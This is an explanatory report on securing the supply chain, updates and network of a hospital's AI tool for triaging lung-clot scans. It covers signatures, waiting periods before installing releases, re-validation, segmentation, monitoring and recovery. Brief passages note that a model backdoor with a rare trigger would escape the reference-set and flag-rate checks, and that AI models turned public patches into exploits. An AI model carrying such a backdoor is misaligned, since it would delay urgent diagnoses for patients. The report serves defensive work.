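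Container images often differ between builds for harmless reasons, such as timestamps, so the supplier has to remove these differences before comparing builds. Retraining doesn't reproduce a model exactly, so the supplier should treat the approved model file as a fixed input to the build and check its hash.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for judging how well a supplier protects its builds. It relies mainly on provenance, a record of the source code, build system and settings that produced a file. Build Level 1 requires only that this record exist. At Level 2, a hosted build service must create and sign it. At Level 3, the service must also isolate builds from one another and block their access to its signing keys, so that a malicious package can't forge the record.

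A user who required a valid record would have rejected the March releases of LiteLLM, which never went through the official build system. The October release did go through that system, so it would have passed a check of where the record came from. Only a check of the source code's origin could have caught it, and only if the record listed the malicious repository from which the system took its code. LiteLLM had planned to add SLSA records after the March attack. In November it also stopped using a stored key to sign its releases. This leaves attackers no signing key to steal, but a hijacked release system would still sign their code.

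### Testing a seven-day wait

A supplier can set its installer to ignore any release less than seven days old. The 2026 attacks suggest that this works well against malware that somebody finds quickly:

| Malicious release | Time available |
|---|---|
| LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI | about 1 hour 45 minutes |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0 container images | about 2 hours 40 minutes |
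| Trivy 0.69.4 | about 3 hours |
| telnyx, a communications package hit in the same campaign as LiteLLM | 3 hours 42 minutes |
| Trivy container images 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 | about 10 hours |

Even a one-day wait would have avoided all of these. The list is biased, though, because it contains only discovered attacks, and noisy malware is easier to discover. Without the bug that crashed FutureSearch's machine, LiteLLM 1.82.8 might have gone undetected for longer.

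Waiting before installing an update does not protect against attackers who delay their attack. The first tampered M.E.Doc update appeared more than ten weeks before NotPetya struck, so a customer who waited seven days would still have installed it. The wait can also fail if the installer relies on a date that the attacker can forge. The commits behind the moved Trivy tags had false dates going back to 2021, so a rule based on those dates would have classified them as old and safe.

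If everyone waited seven days, fewer users would notice a problem in the first week. Security companies would partly make up for this because they scan new packages automatically without using them in products. PyPI still depended on outside reports in March, including 13 about LiteLLM.

Urgent security fixes need an exception to the waiting period. A public fix shows attackers where the flaw is, and LiteLLM (2026) warns that AI agents can use that information to build an attack before users have upgraded. LiteLLM now releases fixes for its most serious flaws privately first. Two common update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, skip the waiting period for security fixes by default.

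For the triage tool, the exception should cover flaws that an incoming scan could trigger, such as a bug in the image decoder, and flaws that outsiders can exploit on the supplier's machines. Most other fixes can wait a week, especially when the hospital only gets updates quarterly. Before using the exception, an engineer should compare the new code with the previous version, confirm that the project's repository has a matching release, and test the package on a machine without credentials. LiteLLM 1.82.7 would have failed the check for a matching release.

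### Evidence a hospital can ask to see

A supplier may refuse to hand over build records that reveal trade secrets, but it can show them during a video call or an audit.

| Control | Useful evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Exact versions | The lock file for the delivered container, with hashes | A list of package names and versions |
| Mirror | A build log showing where each package came from | A statement that the company has a mirror |
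| Waiting period | The installer's settings, and recent exceptions with names and reasons | A written policy |
| Publishing credentials | Who can publish, who can change the approval rules, and when each credential expires | A statement that all staff use two-factor authentication |
| Build integrity | The signed build record and the result of an independent rebuild | A valid signature on the container |

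The hospital can test the lock file by comparing the hashes of a few packages, such as pydicom and Pillow, with those on PyPI. It should also ask whether any of the supplier's machines, including developers' laptops and build machines, ran Trivy 0.69.4 to 0.69.6, the tampered Trivy build steps, or LiteLLM 1.82.7, 1.82.8 or 1.107.0. If any did, the supplier should list the keys it replaced, including those for the hospital's VPN. A supplier that deletes its build logs after 30 days can't give a reliable answer, so the contract should require it to keep them for at least a year.

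### When hospital staff assemble the software

A hospital team that builds its own tool from public packages needs a build machine with some route to the internet, even if the finished tool runs on an isolated server. Malware like that found in LiteLLM could then steal credentials directly from the hospital. The risk is greatest when a researcher's workstation downloads packages and also holds PACS passwords or patient scans.

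The team should build the software on a separate machine with no patient data, no clinical passwords and no connection to the PACS. The team should never install packages directly on the triage server. A finished container can move to the server after a second person has approved it. The signing key should stay on a different device.

A small team probably can't manage reproducible builds or the higher SLSA levels, but it can use a lock file with hashes, a seven-day wait before installing new releases, and a separate build machine. Together these would have kept the 2026 LiteLLM releases off its server. Someone also has to follow security news about the packages, because a lock file keeps installing an old version with known flaws until someone changes it.

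## Accepting and installing updates

A patched library doesn't protect the triage server until the supplier has built it into a release and the hospital has installed that release. Refusing or postponing the release leaves known flaws unpatched, but accepting it brings in new code and sometimes a model whose results on scans differ from those the radiologists are used to.

Isolation makes updating slower because somebody has to fetch each update, check it and move it to the server. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement covering 8.4 million vulnerable machines, in which silent updates patched half in 27 days and manual updates took 41 days. It also cites a study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes did not fully remove the flaw, so the hospital can't assume that an installed update has solved the problem.

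### The procedure, step by step

The hospital should forbid the supplier's engineer from copying updates through the VPN tunnel straight onto the live server. That is the fastest route, but it skips every check below.

| Step | What the hospital does | Usual failure | How it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Notice | Reads the release notes and works out whether the update changes the model | The notes omit a change | Files that the notes don't mention have new hashes |
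| 2. Download | Fetches the update on a separate machine without patient data or PACS passwords | Staff follow a link in a forged email | The address differs from the one in the contract |
| 3. Signature check | Confirms who signed the files and that nobody has changed them since | The tool accepts anyone's valid signature | A test file signed with a stranger's key passes |
| 4. Malware scan | Scans the container and model files with current rules | The scanner skips large or nested files | The scan report lists fewer files than the container holds |
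| 5. Transfer | Moves the files on a clean USB drive and checks them again | The copy is damaged, or the drive carries something else | A hash differs, or an unlisted file appears |
| 6. Staging | Installs the update on a copy of the live server | The copy has a different driver or settings | The update works in staging and fails on the live server |
| 7. Clinical re-validation | Runs the old and new versions on the same local scans | Staff check that the tool runs, but not its answers | The number of flags jumps after release |
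| 8. Limited release | Runs the new version beside the old one before relying on it | The trial is too short to include enough clots | Radiologists report more missed clots weeks later |
| 9. Rollback point | Keeps the old container, models, settings and database, saved before step 8 | The saved copy is incomplete | A practice rollback fails |

The check after the transfer has to use a signature or a cryptographic hash. Some copying tools use a CRC, a short checksum that catches accidental damage. The FDA warns against relying on CRCs for security because they don't protect against deliberate tampering.

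In staging, staff should confirm that the update fixes the flaw and deliberately interrupt one installation to see how the server handles it. The FDA advises manufacturers to plan for updates that stop halfway. A triage server left with a new program and an old model file might still start, and nobody would know which combination of versions was producing the flags.

Rollback creates a conflict between safety and security. The Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends having a procedure for returning to an earlier model. The FDA advises manufacturers to block earlier versions unless safety makes a return absolutely necessary, since an attacker could reinstall an old version to reopen a flaw. The server can meet both recommendations by refusing old versions by default and accepting one only with a special authorisation signed by the supplier, an approach the FDA suggests. The hospital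 should obtain that authorisation with each update, because it may need to roll back at night when the supplier's office is closed. Rollback reopens the old flaw, so the supplier also has to give a date for a corrected release.

### What a signature proves

A valid signature shows that someone with access to the supplier's key approved the files, but not that the supplier meant to release them, that the code has no flaws or that the model is accurate.

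LiteLLM's malicious release of October 2026 had a valid signature, as did a tampered version of SolarWinds' network-management software in 2020. Attackers altered the SolarWinds software during the build, the company signed it, and as many as 18,000 customers installed it. The malicious code stayed inactive for up to two weeks, so a three-day trial in staging would have missed it.

The signature check is still worth doing because it detects any change made to the files after signing, whether on a download site, in an email or on a USB drive. The FDA recommends that devices refuse any update with a missing or invalid signature. Staff who see a failure should call the supplier on the number in the contract, since an attacker who forged the update could have put a false number in the notice.

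The signature should also cover the version number, as the FDA recommends. Otherwise, an attacker could take an old release with a known flaw and a genuine signature, and relabel it as the newest one.

### Signing model files and checking them offline

A signature on the container covers any model inside it. If the supplier delivers the model separately, the model needs its own signature, which should cover its settings and preprocessing files as well as its weights.

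Under OpenSSF Model Signing, a specification from the Open Source Security Foundation, the supplier's tool hashes every file in the model's folder, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. The hospital's tool recomputes the hashes and rejects the model if any file has been changed, removed or added.

The supplier can sign the manifest with an ordinary private key, with a certificate, or through Sigstore, a free public signing service. With Sigstore, a person or build system logs in to prove its identity and receives a certificate that lasts about ten minutes. It signs the manifest with a temporary key, then discards the key. Sigstore records the event in a public log, which the supplier can search for signatures it didn't make. Like LiteLLM's switch away from a stored key, using temporary keys protects against key theft but not against a hijacked build system.

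Signing through Sigstore requires an internet connection, but checking the signature doesn't, because the signature file can include the certificate and a signed receipt from the log. An isolated server can check it as follows:

1. On a connected machine, staff download Sigstore's trusted root, a file with the public keys of its certificate service and log.
2. The supplier states, through a separate channel, which identity will sign its models.
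3. Staff copy the trusted root and the verification tool to the staging and live servers.
4. For each update, they copy over the model and its signature file, then run the tool offline with the expected identity filled in.
5. They repeat the check on the live server after the final copy.

Anyone can get a Sigstore certificate, so a valid signature means very little unless staff check that it belongs to the expected identity. An offline check also can't detect that an attacker recently took over the supplier's account. Staff should use the connected machine to look for warnings of such a compromise before each transfer, and to download a fresh trusted root from time to time because Sigstore replaces its keys.

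With an ordinary key, the hospital only has to store the supplier's public key and confirm its fingerprint by phone. This is easier for a small hospital, but the supplier must then protect a permanent key.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty content file for its Falcon software, which crashed Windows machines around the world. TechTarget's *Global IT outage forces hospitals to cancel appointments* reports that the outage was not a cyberattack and did not affect Mac or Linux machines. The file came from the real supplier through its normal channel, so confirming its origin would not have prevented the crashes.

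The American Hospital Association reported the same day that some hospitals noticed little effect, while others delayed or cancelled procedures, diverted patients and restored systems by hand (AHA, 2024). Mass General Brigham cancelled all non-urgent visits because staff couldn't open patient records or scheduling tools.

A study in *JAMA Network Open* later estimated how many US hospitals the CrowdStrike outage disrupted. The researchers regularly probed hospitals' internet-facing network ports, including those that exchange patient records through the FHIR standard, and looked for services that stopped responding. Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates* reports some disruption at at least 759 hospitals, about a third of the 2,232 the researchers could measure. More than a fifth of the outages involved services that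 patients use or that directly affect them.

This method can both overcount and undercount disruptions. Probes can't detect whether a hospital used CrowdStrike, and Microsoft's Azure cloud had a separate outage that night, so some of the disruptions may have had another cause. Probes also can't reach radiologists' workstations or other systems that aren't internet-facing, so the study missed disruption inside hospitals. It also did not measure whether the loss of services harmed patients.

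The example server runs Linux and would have kept working, though the Windows workstations that display its flags might not have. Customers could stage updates to Falcon's main program by staying on an older version, but that setting didn't apply to content files, so customers who used it still received the faulty file. The hospital should ask the triage supplier whether anything, such as a licence or threshold file, can change outside the quarterly update, and apply the same checks to any file that can.

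### Re-validation on local scans

For step 7, the hospital can use its private set of scans for testing the model, with at least 100 confirmed clots, and add about 400 scans without clots. The set must stay the same between updates so that any difference in results comes from the software.

If a release only fixes security flaws, the old and new versions should give every scan the same score, apart from tiny rounding differences. Larger differences mean that the release contains other changes or that a new library or driver has changed the arithmetic.

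A retrained model will give different scores, so the hospital has to compare the versions scan by scan. Suppose the old version misses 12 of the 100 clots and the new one misses 20. The new version has missed 10 clots that the old one found, and found 2 that the old one missed. If the versions were equally good, each of these 12 scans could have gone either way, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would be

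2 × (1 + 12 + 66) / 4,096 ≈ 0.04

That is low enough to hold the release and ask the supplier for an explanation.

Acceptance tests need to measure more than missed clots, because whether a scan is flagged depends on a threshold. Ardic and Dinc (2026), in *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices*, note that a model can be good at separating patients with a disease from those without it and still give misleading probabilities. If a new triage model scores every scan slightly higher, it ranks the scans as well as before but flags more of them at the same threshold. If false alarms rose from 8% to 20% of clot-free scans, there would be about 39 a day instead of 16. Ardic and Dinc therefore recommend tracking a few measures that cover ranking, the accuracy of the probabilities and performance at the threshold. They also offer a template, not yet validated, for acceptance tests at each site.

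In the limited release, the new version can run silently alongside the old one, receiving the same scans but not writing flags. A jump to 39 false alarms would be obvious on the first day. Missed clots take longer to judge because two weeks of scans include only about 56 clots. A normal model misses about 7 of them, and even a model that misses twice as many might go unnoticed. For an urgent security fix that leaves every score unchanged, a day of silent running is enough.

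Neither test is likely to reveal a backdoor with a rare trigger. The fixed set also becomes less representative as the hospital's scanners or patients change. The hospital should then add a second set and keep the first for comparison.

### Security fixes, model updates and regulatory review

In the US, a manufacturer generally needs a new FDA submission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A change that only strengthens security usually needs documentation but no new submission. A retrained model is more likely to need a new submission, unless the FDA has already authorised a predetermined change control plan covering the retraining.

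Such a plan lets the manufacturer obtain approval for future changes in advance. According to Ardic and Dinc, it should set limits on what may change, specify the tests for each type of change, and connect updates to monitoring of real-world performance. The supplier can then make changes within the plan without another submission. These are likely outcomes for the triage tool, assuming its plan allows retraining on scans from new scanner models:

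| Change | Could it alter the flags? | Likely US treatment |
|---|---|---|
| A Linux security patch | Not normally | Documentation only |
| A library upgrade that fixes a flaw and changes how scans are resized | Yes | The supplier must assess the effect and may need a new submission |
| Retraining for a new scanner, with all the planned tests passed | Yes | Covered by the plan |
| Detecting tears in the aorta as well as clots | Yes | New submission |

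The case in the second row resembles MONAI 1.6.0, which fixes security flaws and also corrects image-processing functions. A supplier could accurately call that upgrade a security fix even though it could also change the model's outputs.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to keep monitoring a device after sale, and significant changes may need a fresh assessment by an outside body. The AI Act allows changes that the provider specified in advance and the original assessment covered.

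A change control plan saves time, but it means no regulator examines the new model before the hospital runs it, so the hospital's re-validation may be the only independent test. The FDA's security guidance also treats a changed algorithm as unlikely to affect cybersecurity if the software's architecture, structure and connections stay the same, and it calls for less documentation of such changes. This approach is reasonable for ordinary software flaws but not for backdoors, so the hospital should ask about training data again for each retrained model.

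Suppliers should deliver security fixes separately from model updates where possible, and the FDA advises manufacturers to consider patches that are independent of feature updates. If a supplier combines an urgent fix with a new model, the hospital has to either accept a model it hasn't tested or leave the flaw unpatched while it tests.

### Reducing a 60-day delay

Suppose a library's developers publish a fix on day 0, the supplier includes it in a release on day 45, and the hospital installs that release on day 60. The durations below are invented, but they illustrate how long each step might take and how much time the supplier and the hospital could save.

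| Part of the delay | Ordinary | Fast | What shortens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier notices the fix | 10 days | 1 day | Comparing the component list with new advisories every day |
| Supplier builds and tests | 10 days | 6 days | Keeping the original build tools and automated tests ready |
| Fix waits for the quarterly release | 25 days | 0 days | Releasing security patches separately |
| Hospital downloads, checks and transfers | 2 days | 1 day | Naming a responsible person and a deputy |
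| Hospital tests in staging and re-validates | 5 days | 2 days | Comparing the scores automatically |
| Update waits for approval | 5 days | 0 days | Agreeing in advance on a procedure for urgent patches |
| Limited release | 3 days | 1 day | Running silently for one day if no score has changed |
| **Total** | **60 days** | **11 days** | |

The supplier accounts for 45 of the 60 days, and it spends more than half of that time waiting. Automation can help suppliers notice and apply fixes. In one study that Lbath and colleagues cite, software projects accepted 65% of automated security updates to their dependencies, and only 3% of the updates broke the build.

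The FDA recommends that manufacturers track the percentage of known flaws they have patched, the time from identifying a flaw to patching it, and the time from a patch's release to its installation on all devices in use. The second figure measures the supplier's delay, but it starts only when someone identifies the flaw. In the example, if that means the day the supplier noticed it, the supplier would report 35 days, although the fix had been public for 45. The third depends on both the supplier and the hospitals, and the supplier can calculate it only if hospitals report when they installed the patch.

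The FDA asks for average fix times, which can hide a slow response to a serious flaw. For example, nine minor fixes that take 10 days each and one critical fix that takes 100 days average 19 days. A hospital should also ask how long the slowest critical fix took.

### How quickly attackers use new flaws

AI can now quickly turn a public fix into a working attack. Lbath and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview used public patches to write attacks on browser engines within hours. Anthropic restricted access to that model, but GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, appeared about four months after partners got access. GLM 5.3 developed attacks on six Firefox releases using only information that was public when each one came out.

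Records of real attacks are less consistent. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) covers 495 flaws that the company added to its list of exploited flaws in the first half of the year. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* summarises figures from the security company Rapid7, which blames AI and automation for faster attacks in 2025.

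| Source | Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lbath and colleagues | Median time from CVE record to CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, if listed within 90 days | 2 to 5 days in each year from 2022 | 2 to 5 days in 2026 |
| Rapid7 | Median time from publication to the same catalogue | 8.5 days | 5 days in 2025 |
| VulnCheck | Median time from CVE publication to known exploitation | 120 days in 2025 | 80 days in early 2026 |
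| VulnCheck | Share exploited by the day of publication | 28.93% in 2025 | 23.43% in early 2026 |

The medians differ mainly because the sources count different flaws. VulnCheck includes flaws that attackers first used years after publication, while Lbath and colleagues leave out anything listed after more than 90 days. Rapid7 appears to include late listings too, since its average fell from 61 days to 28.5. A median that includes old flaws can fall because fewer old flaws enter the list, even if attackers use new ones no faster. VulnCheck found about 200 flaws exploited within 31 days of publication, almost the same as in 2024 and 2025.

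So the evidence that real attacks have generally sped up is still weak. Lbath and colleagues suggest that defenders may have kept pace, or that attackers don't yet use AI widely or in ways the catalogues record. The number of CVE records has changed far more, rising from 39,638 in the first ten months of 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026, which gives suppliers and hospitals many more matches to sort through.

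If a library's fix and its CVE appear on the same day, VulnCheck's figures suggest that between 39% and 50% of exploited flaws would be under attack by the end of the 60-day delay, since about 39% were under attack within 31 days and half within 80. Installing on day 11 instead would help with at most 27% of them, because attackers were already using 23% by the day of publication. These percentages apply only to flaws that attackers use, and VulnCheck added about one such flaw for every 70 CVEs published. Many of these flaws were in website software and other internet-facing products, so the risk to an isolated server is lower.

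A hospital can't treat every patch as urgent. CISA (2026) issued a directive in June that sorts flaws by whether attackers already use them, whether the affected system is publicly exposed, whether an attack can be automated, and how much control an attacker would gain. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists the resulting deadlines of 3, 14 or 60 days or the next major upgrade, with a forensic investigation added in the most serious cases. The directive binds only US federal agencies, but CISA recommends the approach to others.

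Isolating a system doesn't always extend the deadline for patching it. The security company Tenable reads the directive as allowing three days to fix a flaw that attackers already use and that gives them total control, even if the system isn't publicly exposed. If the triage tool's image decoder had such a flaw, the hospital would need a patch sooner than the supplier could deliver one, even on the fast schedule. Until the patch arrived, the hospital would have to stop sending outside scans to the server and have radiologists sort those scans without the tool's flags.

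## Limiting damage, detecting tampering and recovering

Suppose the checks fail, and a quarterly update installs a malicious library on the triage server. The library runs inside the triage program with all of that program's access. The damage it can do depends largely on which machines the server can reach and which passwords are stored there.

### What a malicious library could reach

On a flat network, any machine can connect to any other. If hospital IT also uses one administrator account for every server, and a maintenance script on the triage server contains that account's password, the library can read the password from the script. The attacker can then log in to the archive, the reporting workstations and the backup server.

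Ireland's public health service had a similar weakness when it was attacked in 2021, although the attack began with an email attachment rather than a supplier. PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review the health service commissioned, found that the national network was mostly undivided and that nobody had mapped what its administrators could access. Intruders who started from a single workstation compromised seven hospitals between 8 and 12 May, then ran ransomware on 14 May. The health service switched off all its IT systems, and recovery took more than four months.

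| What the library tries | Flat network, shared account | With the controls below |
|---|---|---|
| Read scans on the server | Succeeds, with about 6,000 scans if the server keeps a month's copies | Succeeds, but with only about 200 if the server deletes them after a day |
| Copy other studies from the PACS | Succeeds for the whole archive | Fails, because the PACS refuses the request |
| Log in to other machines | Succeeds | Fails, because the firewall blocks it and the server holds no password that works elsewhere |
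| Send data out | Succeeds through the supplier's tunnel or a PC with web access | Fails, except perhaps while a supplier session is open |
| Encrypt or delete files | Reaches the archive and its backups | Reaches only the server's own working files |
| Give wrong flags | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The last row stays the same because writing flags is the tool's job. Only monitoring of the results can catch that kind of damage.

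### Controls on the network

The triage server should have its own segment, usually a VLAN (virtual local area network), with a firewall between it and everything else. NHS Digital's *Imaging specific design principles* recommends separate VLANs for the PACS, the scanners and suppliers' remote-access servers. It also recommends mixing device types within a segment, so that one attack doesn't disable every CT scanner, and involving a clinical safety officer in deciding how to group the devices.

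Network segmentation offers little protection if one machine is connected to two segments. *Analyzing medical device connectivity and its effect on cyber security* points out that an attacker who compromises such a machine can cross from one network to the other. The triage server therefore shouldn't have a second network card connected to the office network.

The firewall then needs only a short list of permitted connections:

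| From | To | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | Triage server | New chest CTs |
| Triage server | PACS | Priority flags |
| Triage server | Hospital time server | Correct clock |
| Triage server | Hospital log server | Copies of its logs |
| Administration machine | Triage server | Updates and maintenance |
| Supplier gateway | Triage server | Servicing, during approved sessions only |

The firewall blocks all other traffic in both directions, including web access and lookups of public domain names. The main clinical risk is that someone forgets to allow a connection the tool needs, such as a licence check, and the tool stops producing flags. Recording violations for a few weeks before blocking them should expose most such mistakes.

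Because the archive forwards each new chest CT, the server never has to search for scans, and the PACS can refuse its search and retrieval requests. The PACS should tie this restriction to the server's certificate, not its AE title. If a later version of the tool compared each scan with the patient's previous one, someone would have to allow these requests and limit them to the right studies.

Opening the supplier's tunnel only for approved sessions can delay repairs. If a triage tool fails at 2 a.m., the supplier's engineer may have to wait for the person on call to approve access. That delay is acceptable because radiologists can work without the tool, but the PACS would need a faster exception to the rule.

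### Controls on the server

With minimal privileges, the triage program runs under an account that can read its model, process incoming scans and write flags, but can't administer the machine. Its PACS credential works only for writing flags, and each server has a different administrator password. Because these restrictions give staff more accounts to manage and may delay them in an emergency, the hospital needs a sealed emergency password whose use triggers an alert.

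A read-only software image prevents the running program from changing its own code, model or settings. The program can write only to a temporary folder and a small results database. If an intruder later tries to change the code, the attempt fails, and restarting the container restores the approved version. But if the malicious library came in the update, restarting restores the malware too. The drawback of a read-only image is that nobody can make a quick repair on the live server, because even correcting one bad setting requires a new image.

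An allow-list lets the server run only programs whose hashes the hospital has approved. It can stop an intruder from installing a separate remote-control program or opening a command shell. It doesn't stop the malicious library itself, because the library runs inside Python, which is on the list. Every update needs a new list, and a mistake in that list can stop the tool, just as a missing firewall rule can.

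### Evidence that segmentation works

Basta, Ikram and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Zero-Trust Micro-segmentation Network Security Strategy*, analysed the firewall rules of a "life-care organisation" with 238 machines. The organisation had introduced microsegmentation, which divides a network so finely that each machine can contact only the few others it needs. The number of permitted connections fell from 56,644 to 3,007, a drop of 94.7%.

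An attacker can also move through intermediate machines, and the improvement was much smaller when these indirect routes were counted. The total number of machine-to-machine paths fell by 27.3%, and by 5.6% at a university with 300 machines. Shared services, such as backup and the staff login directory, still connected to many other machines, so the triage server's link to any such service deserves particular attention.

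These figures describe what the rules allowed, and Basta and colleagues didn't observe any attacks. They also assumed that before segmentation every machine could reach every other, which probably exaggerates the improvement. One of the four researchers worked for a company that sells microsegmentation.

Evidence from real attacks is more limited. *AAPM working group on cybersecurity report 438* (Siochi, Balter and colleagues, 2025) describes a ransomware attack on a US proton therapy centre that disabled its desktop computers, phones and treatment-planning system. The attack didn't affect the beam-delivery system, which ran Linux behind firewalls, but it is unclear how much Linux and the firewalls each contributed. Systems began to fail on a Monday, and by Friday the centre was treating 40 patients a day.

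Sellers make stronger claims. According to the trade magazine 24x7, Elisity says its product would limit a ransomware attack at the health system St. Luke's to a single network switch. This claim describes the product's design rather than the outcome of an actual attack. Akamai, another seller, reports that businesses with microsegmentation contain ransomware almost 22% faster on average, but those businesses may also have better security in other ways.

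The main drawback of segmentation seems to be the administrative work. In *Information Technology and Medical Technology Personnel´s Perception Regarding Segmentation of Medical Devices*, a focus-group study of 18 hospital staff, participants welcomed the added security but worried about the extra work. According to Elisity, St. Luke's had tried VLANs first and found them hard to extend across its network. Slower traffic appears to be a smaller problem. In *How segmented is my network?*, Dube (2026) cites a test in which microsegmentation added minimal delay and lost no data.

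Dube also offers a way to estimate what share of the connections between machines a hospital's network blocks. A tester picks 97 pairs of machines at random and checks whether the network's rules allow each pair to connect. If the rules block 58 pairs, or 60%, the share blocked across the whole network is probably between 50% and 70%, however large the network is. The estimate doesn't count indirect routes, and a random sample may not include the triage server, so the hospital has to test that server's connections separately.

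### Monitoring the system

A triage server does much the same thing every day, which makes unusual activity easier to spot than on an office PC. The hospital can set alerts for three kinds of change:

- **Connections.** The server tries to contact a machine that isn't on the firewall's list. One blocked attempt is enough to investigate.
- **Processes.** The triage program starts another program, such as a command shell, that it didn't start in staging.
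- **Files.** The hash of a model, settings or program file changes when nobody has installed an update.

The server should send its logs to another machine immediately, because an intruder may delete the local copies. The hospital also shouldn't base its monitoring software's baseline only on activity recorded after an update, since a malicious library's activity would then count as normal. A better baseline combines the previous version's behaviour with the supplier's list of expected changes.

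Alerts are useful only if someone acts on them. In Ireland, one hospital noticed malicious activity four days before the ransomware ran, another warned the health service two days before, and the antivirus provider emailed the health service's security team the day before. PwC found that none of this led the health service to open an investigation. One hospital and the Department of Health acted and prevented attacks on their own networks. Someone with the authority to disconnect the triage server has to be responsible for its alerts at night and at weekends.

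### Monitoring the results

The hospital can rerun 20 scans from its private reference set every night, which takes half an hour at 1.5 minutes a scan. The set has 100 scans with clots and 400 without, so covering all of it takes 25 nights. Each score should match the one recorded when the hospital approved the version, apart from rounding. Staff should also compare the flags, because a changed threshold alters flags but not scores. The scans should go through the PACS so that the test covers the whole route. They should have invented patient names and be hidden from the clinical worklist.

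The share of daily scans that the tool flags provides a second check. Suppose the tool normally flags 10% of 200 scans, or 20 a day, and something reduces this to 7%, or 14 a day. The number varies by chance, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of such variation) of

√(200 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 4.2 flags a day

A normal tool produces 14 or fewer flags on about one day in ten, so a single low day means little. Over several days, the shortfall grows faster than the chance variation. In nine days, a normal tool produces about 180 flags, with a standard deviation of 12.7. An alarm set three standard deviations below normal goes off at 141 flags or fewer. A tool that flags only 7% of scans will produce about 126 flags in that time and has a 92% chance of setting off the alarm. After five days the chance is only 57%, so the hospital should expect detection to take about nine days. By then, the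 tool will have missed about 54 scans that it would normally have flagged.

Real flag rates vary more than this calculation assumes, because holidays, a new scanner or a change in which patients get scans can shift them. When the alarm goes off, staff should run the full reference set. If its scores and flags haven't changed, the cause is more likely to be the patients than the software.

The flag rate is a weak test for missed clots because most flags are false alarms. If the tool performs like CINA-iPE, only three or four of its 20 daily flags mark a real clot. An alteration that hid every clot but left the false alarms alone would lower the rate to just over 8%, and the flag-rate alarm would take about 26 days to catch it with similar reliability. Comparing flags with the radiologists' reports is much faster. If radiologists find four clots in a day and the tool flags none of them, that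 single day is a strong warning, because a normal tool would miss all four only about once in 4,500 such days.

The Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends also tracking processing time and the distribution of scores. The scores can reveal a small shift sooner than the flags do, because every scan has a score.

A rarely triggered backdoor would escape both the reference set and the flag-rate alarm. If its trigger appears in 1 of 10,000 scans, the backdoor can change at most one flag every 50 days on average, far less than the normal variation.

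### Stopping the tool and isolating the server

If the reference scores change one night and the server also tries to contact an unknown address, the first step is to stop using the results. The PACS administrator turns off the rule that moves flagged scans up the worklist and marks every unread chest CT as untriaged, since the existing flags may be wrong. The radiologist on duty should be able to order this without waiting for IT.

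The Health Sector Coordinating Council describes a graduated response to AI incidents that starts with limiting the rate of use and ends with a full shutdown. For the triage tool, it makes sense to go straight to a full shutdown. The hospital loses some reading time if the shutdown proves needless, but a compromised tool can delay urgent scans and be used to attack the archive.

Next, IT disconnects the server at the network switch and closes the supplier's tunnel, but leaves the machine running. Its memory may contain the malware and the keys it uses, and turning off the power would erase them. An investigator copies the memory, then the disk, and records the hashes of the copies. If the malware is visibly destroying files, saving the disk may matter more than the memory, and unplugging the server is reasonable. The hospital also has to replace every password, key and certificate the server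 held.

Segmentation lets a hospital isolate one server instead of its whole network. Interviewed by Zorz (2026) in *Yes, but securely*, Rocco Saviano of Italy's Istituto Nazionale Tumori says his cancer hospital prefers this response because it keeps the systems needed for patient care running. If the logs show that the intruder has already reached the PACS, the hospital will have to disconnect more systems.

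### Working without flags

While the AI tool is off, radiologists return to the manual worklist. The conventional order is first in, first out (*Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*), but the department should still read emergency requests first. It can also ask doctors to phone when they suspect a lung clot. The manager needs to tell everyone that the tool is off, because a radiologist who doesn't know may take a missing flag as reassurance.

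Losing the PACS as well is far more disruptive. After a 2020 attack on a hospital in the Cleveland Clinic's referral network, radiologists read images at the scanner's console, wrote reports on paper and saved scans on CDs and DVDs. Siochi and colleagues report that staff later had to send the images to the archive by hand and dictate the reports again. At the University of Vermont Medical Center, restoring radiology viewing took 40 days.

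*Cybersecurity as it relates to perfusion* (Lung, 2026) recommends keeping paper copies of downtime procedures and practising the procedures regularly. The copies should include phone numbers, because the Irish health service lost its email and networked phones along with its clinical systems.

### Notifying the supplier and the authorities

The hospital should call the supplier straight away on the number in the contract. It should give the component's name, version and hash, because other customers may have installed the same one. The supplier can help interpret the evidence, but it shouldn't get remote access to the server until the investigator has finished copying it.

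The Health Sector Coordinating Council lists three kinds of US reporting duty to check: reporting harm involving medical devices under 21 CFR Part 803, reporting breaches of patient data to the Office for Civil Rights, and any reporting required by state or other federal rules. In England, operators of essential health services must report an incident within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, according to DHSC's *The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018*. The EU is stricter, requiring an early warning within 24 hours for significant incidents. A hospital can't wait for a full explanation before sending any of these reports.

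### Restoring a verified earlier version

The Health Sector Coordinating Council advises returning to a known good version of the model, then repeating the validation in a shorter form in the current environment. However, the last version before the alarm may also contain the malicious component. The intruders in the Irish attack were inside for eight weeks before anyone contained them, and M.E.Doc's customers received three tampered updates. Staff should search the component lists and hashes of every saved version to find when the component first appeared.

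The restoration can then follow this order:

1. Rebuild the server from a clean operating system, because nobody can be sure of finding everything an intruder left behind.
2. Check the signatures and hashes of the older release against records kept on another machine.
3. Install it with new passwords and keys, using the supplier's authorisation to go back a version.
4. Run the full reference set and compare the scores and flags with those from the version's original approval.
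5. Run the tool silently for a few days, then turn the flags back on and continue with closer monitoring.

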